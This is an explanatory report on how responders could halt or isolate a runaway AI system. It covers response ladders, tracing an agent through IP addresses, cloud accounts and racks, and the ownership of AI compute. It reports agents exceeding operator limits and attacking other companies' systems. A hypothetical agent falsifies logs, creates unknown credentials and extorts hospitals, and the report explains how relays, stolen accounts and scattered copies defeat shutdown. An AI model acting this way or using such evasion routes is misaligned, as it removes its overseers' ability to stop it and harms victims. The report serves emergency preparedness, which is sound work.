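# Chokepoints for halting AI compute and connectivity in an emergency

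## What has to stop when a running AI system is halted

Halting a running AI system means stopping the machines that compute its outputs or cutting the connections that carry those outputs elsewhere. Operators routinely do both, for instance when they restart a server or retire an old model. Halting is harder in an emergency, when operators have lost control of the system and it may be working against them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, defines this loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

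Between May and September 2026, the leading developers disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents exceeded the limits their operators had set. In one, agents being tested internally broke into another company's production systems. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incident reports from January 2025 onward. Thirteen involved agents that continued when they could have stopped, and in 20 the surrounding computer environment did not block the forbidden action. These incidents were small compared with the scenarios that worry emergency planners. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that local interventions could probably have dealt with the incidents so far.

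AI has no single off button, although members of Congress have proposed bills requiring an AI "kill switch". In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), the French researcher Thierry Poibeau told the news agency AFP that "there's no single person who controls AI as a whole." The infrastructure does have a number of chokepoints, places where a few actors can stop the activity of many machines. A lever is an action taken at a chokepoint to stop or limit a running system. The lever holder is the firm or public body technically able to take that action, regardless of who has the right to order it.

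### The parts of a running system

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes an AI model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

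A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers learned during training. The file produces no outputs until an operator loads it into the memory of specialized chips, often many chips spread over several servers. Each running copy is called an instance, and running a trained model to produce outputs is called serving, or inference. Developers keep many instances of a popular model running at once. If a model is open-weight, anyone on the internet can download the file and start an instance without asking the developer.

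An agent also needs a program, usually called a harness, that sends requests to the model, carries out the actions the model's output calls for, and returns the results to the model. The harness may run on a laptop while the model runs in a data center on another continent, so a single agent can be running in two places.

The servers are in data centers. Some belong to hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing firms, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. Others are in colocation data centers, whose owners rent out space, power and cooling to customers with their own machines. Cloud customers work through accounts managed by the provider's control plane, the software that starts, stops and configures machines. The data centers get electricity from the public grid and, when that fails, from on-site sources such as batteries and generators.

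A data center connects to the outside through other companies' networks. The internet is made up of autonomous systems, which are networks that each have one operator. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. A network can pay another to carry its traffic to the whole internet (transit), or two networks can exchange their own customers' traffic directly (peering). Many networks connect at internet exchange points, which are sites built for that purpose. A data center may have several of these connections at once.

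To compute, an AI system needs its weights in memory, working chips, the fast internal links between those chips, power and cooling. It can compute without the internet, but to act on the outside world it needs an external connection and the passwords, keys and accounts that give it access to other people's systems. An agent wired to robots or industrial equipment in the same building could act without that connection. The cloud account matters for both computing and acting, because the provider can use it to take away the machines as well as the access.

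Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives a longer list of what he calls survival dependencies: data centers, networks, power, autonomous robots and production facilities. He argues that an AI system would need all five to function at global scale, though some of them could be enough for it to survive locally. Robots and production facilities matter to a system that must repair and replace its own hardware, but data centers, networks and power matter far more in the first hours of an emergency.

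### Shutdown, isolation and a halt to training

Shutdown stops a system's computation, while isolation cuts its communication with the outside and may leave the computation running. The two look alike to an outside observer because the system stops responding in both cases. An isolated instance keeps its working memory, which investigators may want to examine, and it can resume communicating as soon as somebody restores the link. A shutdown ends the instance, but the weights remain on disk, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can start another.

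Where the model and the agent's harness run determines which of the two an action achieves. Unplugging the network cable of the server that runs the harness stops the agent if the model runs elsewhere, because the harness receives no further outputs from the model. If the model runs on the same server, the agent keeps working without a network connection.

Isolating an AI system or shutting it down does not by itself end the incident. Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment and threat neutralization. Containment, which includes both isolation and shutdown, removes the network, computing or power that the system depends on, but the system may survive in a contained state. Neutralization removes the threat before responders relax containment. If they skip that step, relaxing containment restores the conditions they started with. The hard case is an adversarial system that has left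 dormant copies on scattered devices and restarts from one of them.

Proposals to halt training aim to keep more dangerous models from being created. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes limits on the computing power that developers may use for training, and criteria for choosing which data centers to monitor. Halting training and halting a running system involve some of the same tools, such as chip off-switches, but a training limit does not stop an instance that is already running. Serving a model also takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, 2026).

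### A ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues wrote a white paper on electricity for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University. Its main finding is that US authorities could not lawfully cut a data center's power fast enough. They arrange the possible responses on a six-rung ladder, with the most costly and least precise at the end, to show where a power cut belongs. A "deployer" here is a firm that uses a developer's model.

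| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or no human is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
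| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computing outside US jurisdiction |

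Rungs 3, 4 and 6 are forms of shutdown. Rung 5 is isolation, and so for the most part is rung 2.

The paper includes a hypothetical case in which several rungs fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm falsified logs, so monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks. It also creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a full list to revoke. The developer can't shut down the model because the license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Rungs 1 to 3 therefore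 fail, even though the agent doesn't need superhuman abilities. According to the paper, agents have already obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

According to Colgan and colleagues, cutting the power becomes relevant when the earlier steps fail in one of four ways: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or the people in charge cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These failures are not independent, so we cannot assume they are unlikely to happen together. A capable system could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order, and an adversarial system would try to cause them all at once.

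Gruetzemacher arrives at much the same order for adversarial incidents. Monitoring and targeted isolation come first, then network shutdown and denial of computing, and finally the shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure. The agreement is some reassurance that the order is sensible, but it is little evidence of whether any step would work, because both schemes are based on reasoning about scenarios rather than on drills.

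The ladder also gives each rung a single place on the scale from precise to damaging, although most rungs cover a wide range. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options by the level of the technology at which somebody intervenes, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level includes both precise and blunt actions. On the network, an operator can temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections between a great many. In the infrastructure, it can disconnect one chip or a whole data center. A blunt action on a low rung may therefore do more damage than a careful one higher up.

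Each level also has one or more "intervention owners", CSET's term for lever holders, who need not be the developer or owner of the technology. A provider can stop someone who misuses a commercial model comparatively easily, by filtering the person's address or withdrawing access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several owners to take a combination of broader actions. Whoever gives the order must identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive action that would end it, who can carry out that action and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

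### When a shutdown can work

Any shutdown depends on three conditions: people notice the danger in time, they know which hardware to stop, and stopping it does less harm than leaving it on.

Noticing that an AI system needs to be halted is difficult. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested the monitoring around its model Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Half of them escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. Even a clear alarm may not settle whether to act, because there are no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, as Somani and colleagues found. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of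 Control Risk* proposes borrowing "indications and warning", the method intelligence agencies use to watch for signs of a coming threat.

Bouke's model shows why an alarm is worth little unless it leads to a stop. Take an agent whose task it cannot complete within its limits, and which keeps trying. On each attempt there is a chance *e* that it produces an effect outside those limits, a chance *g* that it stops safely by itself, and a chance *d* that a monitor ends the run. If these chances stay constant and the number of attempts has no cap, the probability of an eventual escape is

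$$\frac{e}{e+g+d}$$

If *e* is 1% and the other two are zero, the agent is certain to escape eventually. A monitor with a 1% chance of ending the run at each attempt lowers the probability of escape to 50%, and one with a 9% chance lowers it to 10%. A monitor that cannot stop the run leaves *d* at zero, so the probability of escape does not change. These numbers are only an illustration, since the real chances would shift as the agent learned, but the advantage of a monitor that can stop the run does not depend on them.

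A running AI system is much easier to halt when responders know which hardware it is on. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial" ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a global one is almost impossible. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told AFP that if an AI spread a self-replicating worm, responders would have to stop every copy at the same time, "device by device by device". For this reason, Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order. Delay can also make an easy case hard, because a court-ordered disconnection could take long enough for an agent to copy itself, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity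 Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026).

The shutdown itself can also do harm. Papernot expects computing power to become less usable as a kill switch as institutions automate more of their work, because legitimate functions would "grind to a stop" as well. In the most extreme response on Gruetzemacher's scale, responders cut power to whole regions and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse, and the loss of electricity could threaten people on life support. Vermeer thinks firms also have incentives not to use even a trivial kill switch, because shutting down their own systems brings competitive and operational losses.

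Some rough arithmetic connects the three conditions. Let *p* be the probability that the system really is out of control, *q* the probability that the action stops it, *L* the harm it would otherwise do, and *C* the cost of the action. On expected harm alone, halting is worthwhile when

$$p \times q \times L > C$$

If the suspicion has a 10% chance of being right (*p*) and the shutdown has a 50% chance of working (*q*), the shutdown is justified only if the harm it would prevent is more than 20 times the losses it would cause. Waiting for better evidence raises *p*, but it also gives the system time to spread, which lowers *q*. People can justify a narrower, less disruptive action while they are still unsure. Nobody will have good values for these quantities during an incident, which is a reason to estimate the losses from each shutdown option beforehand.

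### Five questions for every lever

*Reach* is the share of the system that a lever can stop. A developer's command may end every instance on its own servers but miss a stolen copy of the weights. *Speed* covers the total time from the decision until the machines stop running or communicating, including the time needed to find the right person and obtain an order. *Selectivity* is how well a lever spares everything else, such as other customers in the same building.

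*Reversibility* matters because some alarms will be false. To guard against accidental failures, such as runaway interactions among many agents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that can be reset quickly. People will use a lever more readily if they can undo its effect within minutes, although a quick reset also helps a system that has survived the interruption. The last question is who the *holder* is and whether it may act alone. A utility may be able to open the breaker that feeds a data center but lack the legal authority to do so on its own judgment.

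## Finding the machines the system runs on

A cloud provider has to know which account to suspend, a technician has to know which rack to disconnect, and a utility has to know which building's power to cut. Only the broadest measures, such as blacking out a region or cutting a country's internet links, work without knowing where the system is running, and they do the most damage. Colgan and colleagues list the difficulty of physically locating an agent as one of five problems that could defeat a shutdown order.

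The search is shortest when the system runs on its developer's own machines, because the developer has records of the instances it started. But someone still has to trace the damage back to the developer. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face only when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked.

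### From a network address to a rack

Suppose a hospital finds an intruder in its systems and suspects an AI agent. Its logs give the time of each connection and the IP address it came from, which identifies a machine or network on the internet. An investigator can use public records to trace that address to a network operator within minutes. Five regional registries publish which organization holds each block of addresses, and BGP routing data show which network, or autonomous system, is currently announcing the block. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also publish lists of their cloud addresses, usually with the region where each range is in use. A region can contain many buildings, and an outsider generally can't narrow the location further.

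The remaining records are private. The provider's logs show which customer had the address at the time of the attack. The exact time matters because cloud providers reassign addresses between customers. The control plane records which physical server hosts the customer's virtual machine, a software-defined computer that may share the server with others. The provider's inventory lists the server's building and rack.

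| What the responder needs | Record | Who holds it | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Address registries, BGP routes | Public | Another machine relayed the traffic |
| Customer | Address and account logs | Cloud provider | The account belongs to a reseller, or somebody stole it |
| Server | Control plane | Cloud provider | The customer runs its own machines |
| Building and rack | Equipment inventory, lease | Cloud provider or colocation operator | The colocation operator doesn't know what its tenant's machines are doing |
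| Location of the model | Outgoing connections of the machine that runs the harness | That machine's owner or host | The logs are missing or false |

A responder can give the provider the IP address and the time, and the provider can look up the account and suspend it without handing over the customer's records. This is faster than obtaining the records, because the provider may want a court order before releasing them. US law lets providers give the government customer records without one when they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury, but it doesn't require them to.

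Relays are the most common interruption in a trace. Proxy services forward traffic under their own addresses, so investigators have to continue from whatever records the proxy's operator kept, and some operators keep no logs. A relay can also be a hijacked home router whose owner doesn't know it is forwarding traffic. Each relay adds another party to contact, possibly in another country.

Resellers rent capacity from a large provider and sell it on, so the provider may not know who the reseller's customers are. The provider can still suspend the reseller's entire account, but this also cuts off every other customer on it. A responder who can't complete the trace can therefore often still act, but less selectively.

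Stolen accounts cause a different problem, because the trace works but ends at a victim. In the hypothetical case from Colgan and colleagues, the provider's records would have pointed to the firm that deployed the agent, a legitimate customer. The provider can still stop those machines, but the system's other machines are harder to find because accounts stolen from different victims have nothing obvious in common.

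A private cluster may have no cloud provider to contact. The IP address leads to the firm that owns the machines or to the company that sells it transit, and only the firm knows what each server is running. If the firm cannot be reached, or the agent has deceived it, the colocation operator can identify the firm's cage, the locked area that holds its machines, and cut off everything inside.

Even a complete trace may find only part of the agent. The address in the hospital's logs belongs to the machine that sent the traffic, which probably runs the harness. The model may be on another machine, serving hundreds of other agents. To find it, the responder has to run a second trace from the harness's outgoing connections. If these lead to a commercial developer's service, the developer can identify the account and withdraw access, but if they lead to a rented server with a copy of the weights,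 the responder has to repeat the whole tracing process for that server.

### How little hardware a large model needs

The second trace may end at a single server. To serve a model at normal speed, an operator needs enough accelerators (AI chips) to hold the weights in memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters, as the individual weights are called, multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each,

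$$10^{12} \times 1 \text{ byte} = 1{,}000 \text{ GB}$$

Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 GB of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

$$8 \times 141 \text{ GB} = 1{,}128 \text{ GB}$$

The weights therefore just fit on one server. The remaining 128 GB holds the text that the model is working on, which limits how many agents the server can run at once. If the operator stores each parameter in two bytes, the same model takes 2,000 GB and needs two servers. Using half a byte reduces accuracy somewhat, but the model then takes 500 GB and fits on four accelerators. A trillion parameters is a realistic size, since Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about that many.

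Training uses far more hardware. By 2025, developers were running training clusters with more than 100,000 accelerators, or at least 12,500 eight-accelerator servers. The sites under construction are larger. Mitchell reports in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (2026) that the Ohio campus where OpenAI will be the tenant has an initial planned capacity of 4.25 gigawatts. That is roughly 400,000 times the power draw of an eight-accelerator server, which is about 10 kilowatts. A site that large is visible on satellite images, but neither the appearance nor the electricity use of a single server would distinguish it from the other equipment in an ordinary server room.

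An AI system needs at least one server to run, and a system that did harm on a large scale would probably need many. Using many servers makes the system as a whole easier to notice, but they don't have to be in one place. Training usually needs fast links among all the chips, while separate instances of a finished model can run in different buildings under different customers' names.

### Data centers and personal computers

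*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a July 2025 workshop paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a short appendix on emergencies. The appendix describes shutting down a system confined to data centers as "relatively technically straightforward". In its optimistic scenario, the system has reached only a few data centers, which responders can easily find and switch off.

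In the pessimistic scenario, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Tracing them could then be "very difficult or effectively impossible", and the authors don't know whether any shutdown would be technically feasible. They suggest research into switching off parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons that could reach a very large number of machines, none of which would require locating each machine. Tools that detect AI-written text, or watermarks hidden in a model's output, might help to identify a system's activity, but knowing that an AI wrote a text does not reveal which machine produced it.

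The appendix lists options based on reasoning, without tests or worked cases. Memory limits also complicate the list. Personal computers typically have tens of gigabytes of memory or less, so a trillion-parameter model would have to be divided among many of them and would run very slowly over home connections. A system that appears to be on thousands of personal computers may therefore be thousands of harnesses that depend on a few servers, and those servers are worth looking for first. This is less reassuring for small models, which fit on personal computers and are becoming more capable.

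The term "data center" is too broad. A hyperscaler's building has staff on duty and a full inventory, and the company's security team can be reached by phone. A rack in a university basement or a small firm's rented cage may have none of these. Shutting down the rack is just as simple technically, but finding it could take days.

To make it harder for a system to spread in the first place, Barnett and his coauthors would also require strict identity checks on the services it might use: cloud computing, online finance and platforms for hiring freelancers. The US government has already drafted such checks for cloud computing.

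### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed "know your customer" rules, modeled on those for banks, for companies that rent out servers, storage and networking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains that providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report to the department. They would also have to report transactions in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model with potential for malicious use. The duties would extend to foreign resellers of US cloud services, where it is often impossible to trace an address to a customer. The rules might also cover relays. Slack, Duffy and colleagues' *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the proposal's broad definition includes proxy services, content delivery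 networks (which store copies of websites close to their users) and the services that translate domain names into addresses.

The Department of Commerce has not finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as a proposal in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

In an emergency, verified identities would give the provider a real person to call and a way to find other accounts under the same name. They would help less against the systems that are hardest to stop. The proposal covers foreign customers, so it would miss an agent using an American firm's account. A check at sign-up also doesn't catch someone who takes over an account later. The reporting duty covers training, which an escaped system may never need to do again.

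A different rule did take effect, on November 19, 2026. US export controls had long restricted shipping advanced chips to China but not renting out the same chips over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing fell outside its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To comply, data centers must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Those that already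 serve such companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a license.

The rule treats anything above 12 million units of total processing performance as "significant." This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the computing across data centers linked to work as one. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers. A customer could stay far below it and still run dozens of copies of a trillion-parameter model. The threshold makes sense for a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from renting computing power on a large scale, but it limits the rule's use for tracing an escaped system, because a provider may know a great deal about its largest Chinese customers and very little about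 a small customer from any country.

### Registers of AI chips

Customer records help a responder who starts from an address. A register of chips would let responders start from a list of places with enough hardware to run the system. If the trace from an address failed at a relay, they could still ask the owners of all suitable machines in a region to check them. *OHGOOD: A coordination body for compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an international register that would record when a manufacturer makes a chip and when anyone sells, rents out or destroys it. The rental entries would matter most in an emergency, because a chip's owner is often not its user.

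Barnett and his coauthors see no technological hurdle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centers periodically. They rate chips that report their own location as much less ready, with not even a working prototype. These ratings are preliminary estimates from 2025, but they suggest that a basic register would mainly require obliging companies to report what they already know.

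No government had a complete register in early December 2026, though US export policy was producing parts of one. In March, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described draft regulations that would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators and so created a record of nearly every shipment abroad. The November rule is much narrower. It adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips going to US-based companies there if the government receives the required reports.

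The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further for exported chips. As drafted, it requires a way to verify where they are, through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defense bill, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

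The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at a chip's approved destination, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. This objection matters less in an emergency than in a smuggling case, because most owners of a machine that an AI system had taken over would want responders to find it. In those cases, an inventory a few months old would still give responders a good starting point.

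The larger gap is that the bill covers only chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries, so even a perfect inventory under it would leave out the chips inside the United States.

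## Who owns and operates AI computing capacity

Even without a register of chips, responders could reach most of the world's AI hardware through a short list of companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimates of which companies own this hardware, based on chip makers' revenue reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 on 8-bit arithmetic. By this measure, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

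Cloud market shares measure what customers spend on renting computers of every kind, most of which have no AI chips. The market research firm Synergy put Amazon at about 29% of this spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. Although Google is third in the cloud market, it is first in AI computing power. It owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. Meta has one of the largest stocks of AI chips but no cloud business. In an emergency, cloud market shares are the better guide to who could stop an agent's harness, which runs on ordinary computers, while ownership of AI chips is the better guide to who could stop the model.

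### Specialist GPU clouds

Specialist GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", rank below the hyperscalers and rent out little besides AI chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud, with about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. There are at least dozens of others, including Lambda and Nebius.

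Neoclouds rent to hyperscalers as well as to AI developers. Microsoft rents some of their capacity out to its own customers, so a Microsoft customer can be using a machine that Microsoft doesn't own. Meta rents from CoreWeave and Google. Nvidia invests in neoclouds to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market. This may be having an effect, since the five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue fell to slightly over half in the quarter ending in January 2026.

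The ownership figures are almost a year old. Quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the chips delivered in 2026 have more computing power than all the chips those figures cover. The ranking of the largest owners has probably changed less than the totals, but nobody has published a complete count for late 2026.

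### Where the chips are

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports from customs and production data that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are slower models.

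Chinese companies' share is smaller when measured by ownership, at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes the computing power they rent abroad and chips smuggled past US export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at about 660,000 H100e, or 3% of the world total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. American hyperscalers own data centers in many countries, so an order from a US headquarters can stop machines abroad.

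The largest sites are all in the United States. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. IT power in the table below is the electrical capacity for the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Site | Owner of the machines | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
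| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

These five sites have 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, out of 15.7 gigawatts across all 99 sites. By contrast, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. In August, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counted three Chinese sites among the roughly 60 that Epoch AI then tracked. The power figures are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives each an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

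In an emergency, a list of owners would be more useful than a list of large sites. Epoch AI estimates that the 99 tracked sites held 46% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide on December 3, 2026, with a range from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in data centers below 100 megawatts, which outsiders have trouble finding. The owners know where these are, so officials could reach machines that no public map shows by calling Google or Microsoft.

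### How many owners would have to act

Suppose responders know that a dangerous system is running but not where, and ask owners to stop or inspect all their AI chips. The number of owners they need to ask depends on how much of the world's capacity they want to cover. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were installed and running. The shares below are each owner's stock divided by the 20 million sold.

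| Owner | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 46% | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 75% |
| xAI | 3% | 78% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 5% | 83% |
| Everyone else | 17% | 100% |

**Half** takes three owners. Oracle bought 7% to 8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025 and a smaller share before that, so it can hardly own more than 8% of the world total. That leaves at least 38% for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and the two largest of them must own at least two thirds of this amount:

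$$25\% + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 38\% \approx 50\%$$

Two owners would not be enough, because no company other than Google has close to a quarter.

About a dozen owners together hold four fifths of AI computing capacity. The seven companies in the table hold 78%, and Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100e, adds 0.6%. If CoreWeave really is larger than the next 15 neoclouds combined, those 15 average less than 0.3% each, and about five of them would be needed to supply the rest. The count could be lower if it included a few large Chinese companies, but Epoch AI does not break down the Chinese total by company.

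Covering **95%** of AI computing capacity would require about a hundred owners to act. Beyond the first seven, responders would need owners who hold another 17% of the total, or 3.4 million H100e. If the remaining owners had 57,000 H100e each, the most that those 15 neoclouds can average, 60 more would have to act. If they had 25,000 each, 136 would. The true distribution is unknown, so these results indicate only the order of magnitude. Chinese companies would have to be among them, because their legal purchases and the smuggled chips come to about 8% of the total, which leaves only 92% with all other owners.

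These percentages measure how much computing a system could lose, which limits how many copies it can run and how much harm they can do at once. They are a bad measure of whether it can survive. The 5% left over after the widest of these shutdowns is a million H100e, about as much as the entire Abilene site. The eight-chip H200 server that holds a trillion-parameter model counts as about 8 H100e, so the remaining hardware could in principle run

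$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8} = 125{,}000 \text{ copies}$$

That is an upper limit, because other people are using most of those machines, some have less memory, and the system would first have to copy its weights onto them. Still, leaving room for no more than a thousand copies would mean stopping 99.96% of the total, or all but 8,000 H100e. A shutdown on that scale would have to account for thousands of owners, from Google to a university department with one suitable server. The totals also leave out gaming computers and most other consumer hardware, which can run smaller models.

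Shutting down the computers of a few owners is therefore enough to shrink an AI system drastically, but eliminating one that has spread would mean reaching more owners than anyone could manage.

### From the developer to the utility

Most owners of AI chips don't develop the models that run on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Together with xAI, they used only about 20% to 30% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, search features and other companies' models.

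A cloud provider and a building owner usually sit between an AI developer and the power grid, and each can stop something different. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It is by far the largest user of Trainium. In January 2026, two data centers that Amazon had built for it held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, perhaps half of all those in use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. At one of the two, New Carlisle, Amazon provides the cloud service and owns the machines, and Indiana Michigan Power is the local utility.

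Other sites involve more companies. At Abilene, OpenAI uses the computing power, Oracle buys the chips, and the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site or share in it. OpenAI appears to have no stake in the site, though many of its models run there.

| Link | Example | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | The instances it runs itself, on every cloud and chip type | Copies on machines outside its accounts |
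| Cloud provider | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | The developer's machines in that provider's cloud | The same model on other clouds |
| Building owner | Crusoe and Blue Owl at Abilene | Power, cooling or cables for a room or a whole building | Other buildings |
| Utility | Indiana Michigan Power at New Carlisle | Grid electricity for the site | Machines on on-site power |

The closer a company is to the electric utility in the supply chain, the less precisely it can choose what to shut down. Anthropic can withdraw one version of Claude and leave another running. Amazon can suspend Anthropic's account without affecting other customers, but it may not know which model is on which server. A building owner sees only locked racks and a power bill, not what the servers are running.

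Only the developer can reach every cloud at once, so if Anthropic's own staff or systems were compromised, Amazon, Google and its other suppliers would each have to act. Spreading a model over several clouds keeps it available to customers when one cloud fails, and would also help an escaped system keep running. The differences between the clouds' chips offer little protection. A thief who had the weights but only the Trainium software would need to do more work to run the model on Nvidia servers. However, Anthropic has already done that work, and a system inside its network could copy the Nvidia software along with the weights.

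A developer's control over its models is limited even within the clouds it uses. Hyperscalers sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through their own cloud services, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The cloud provider runs these services and controls the customers' accounts, so responders would need the provider's help to stop an agent that uses a model this way.

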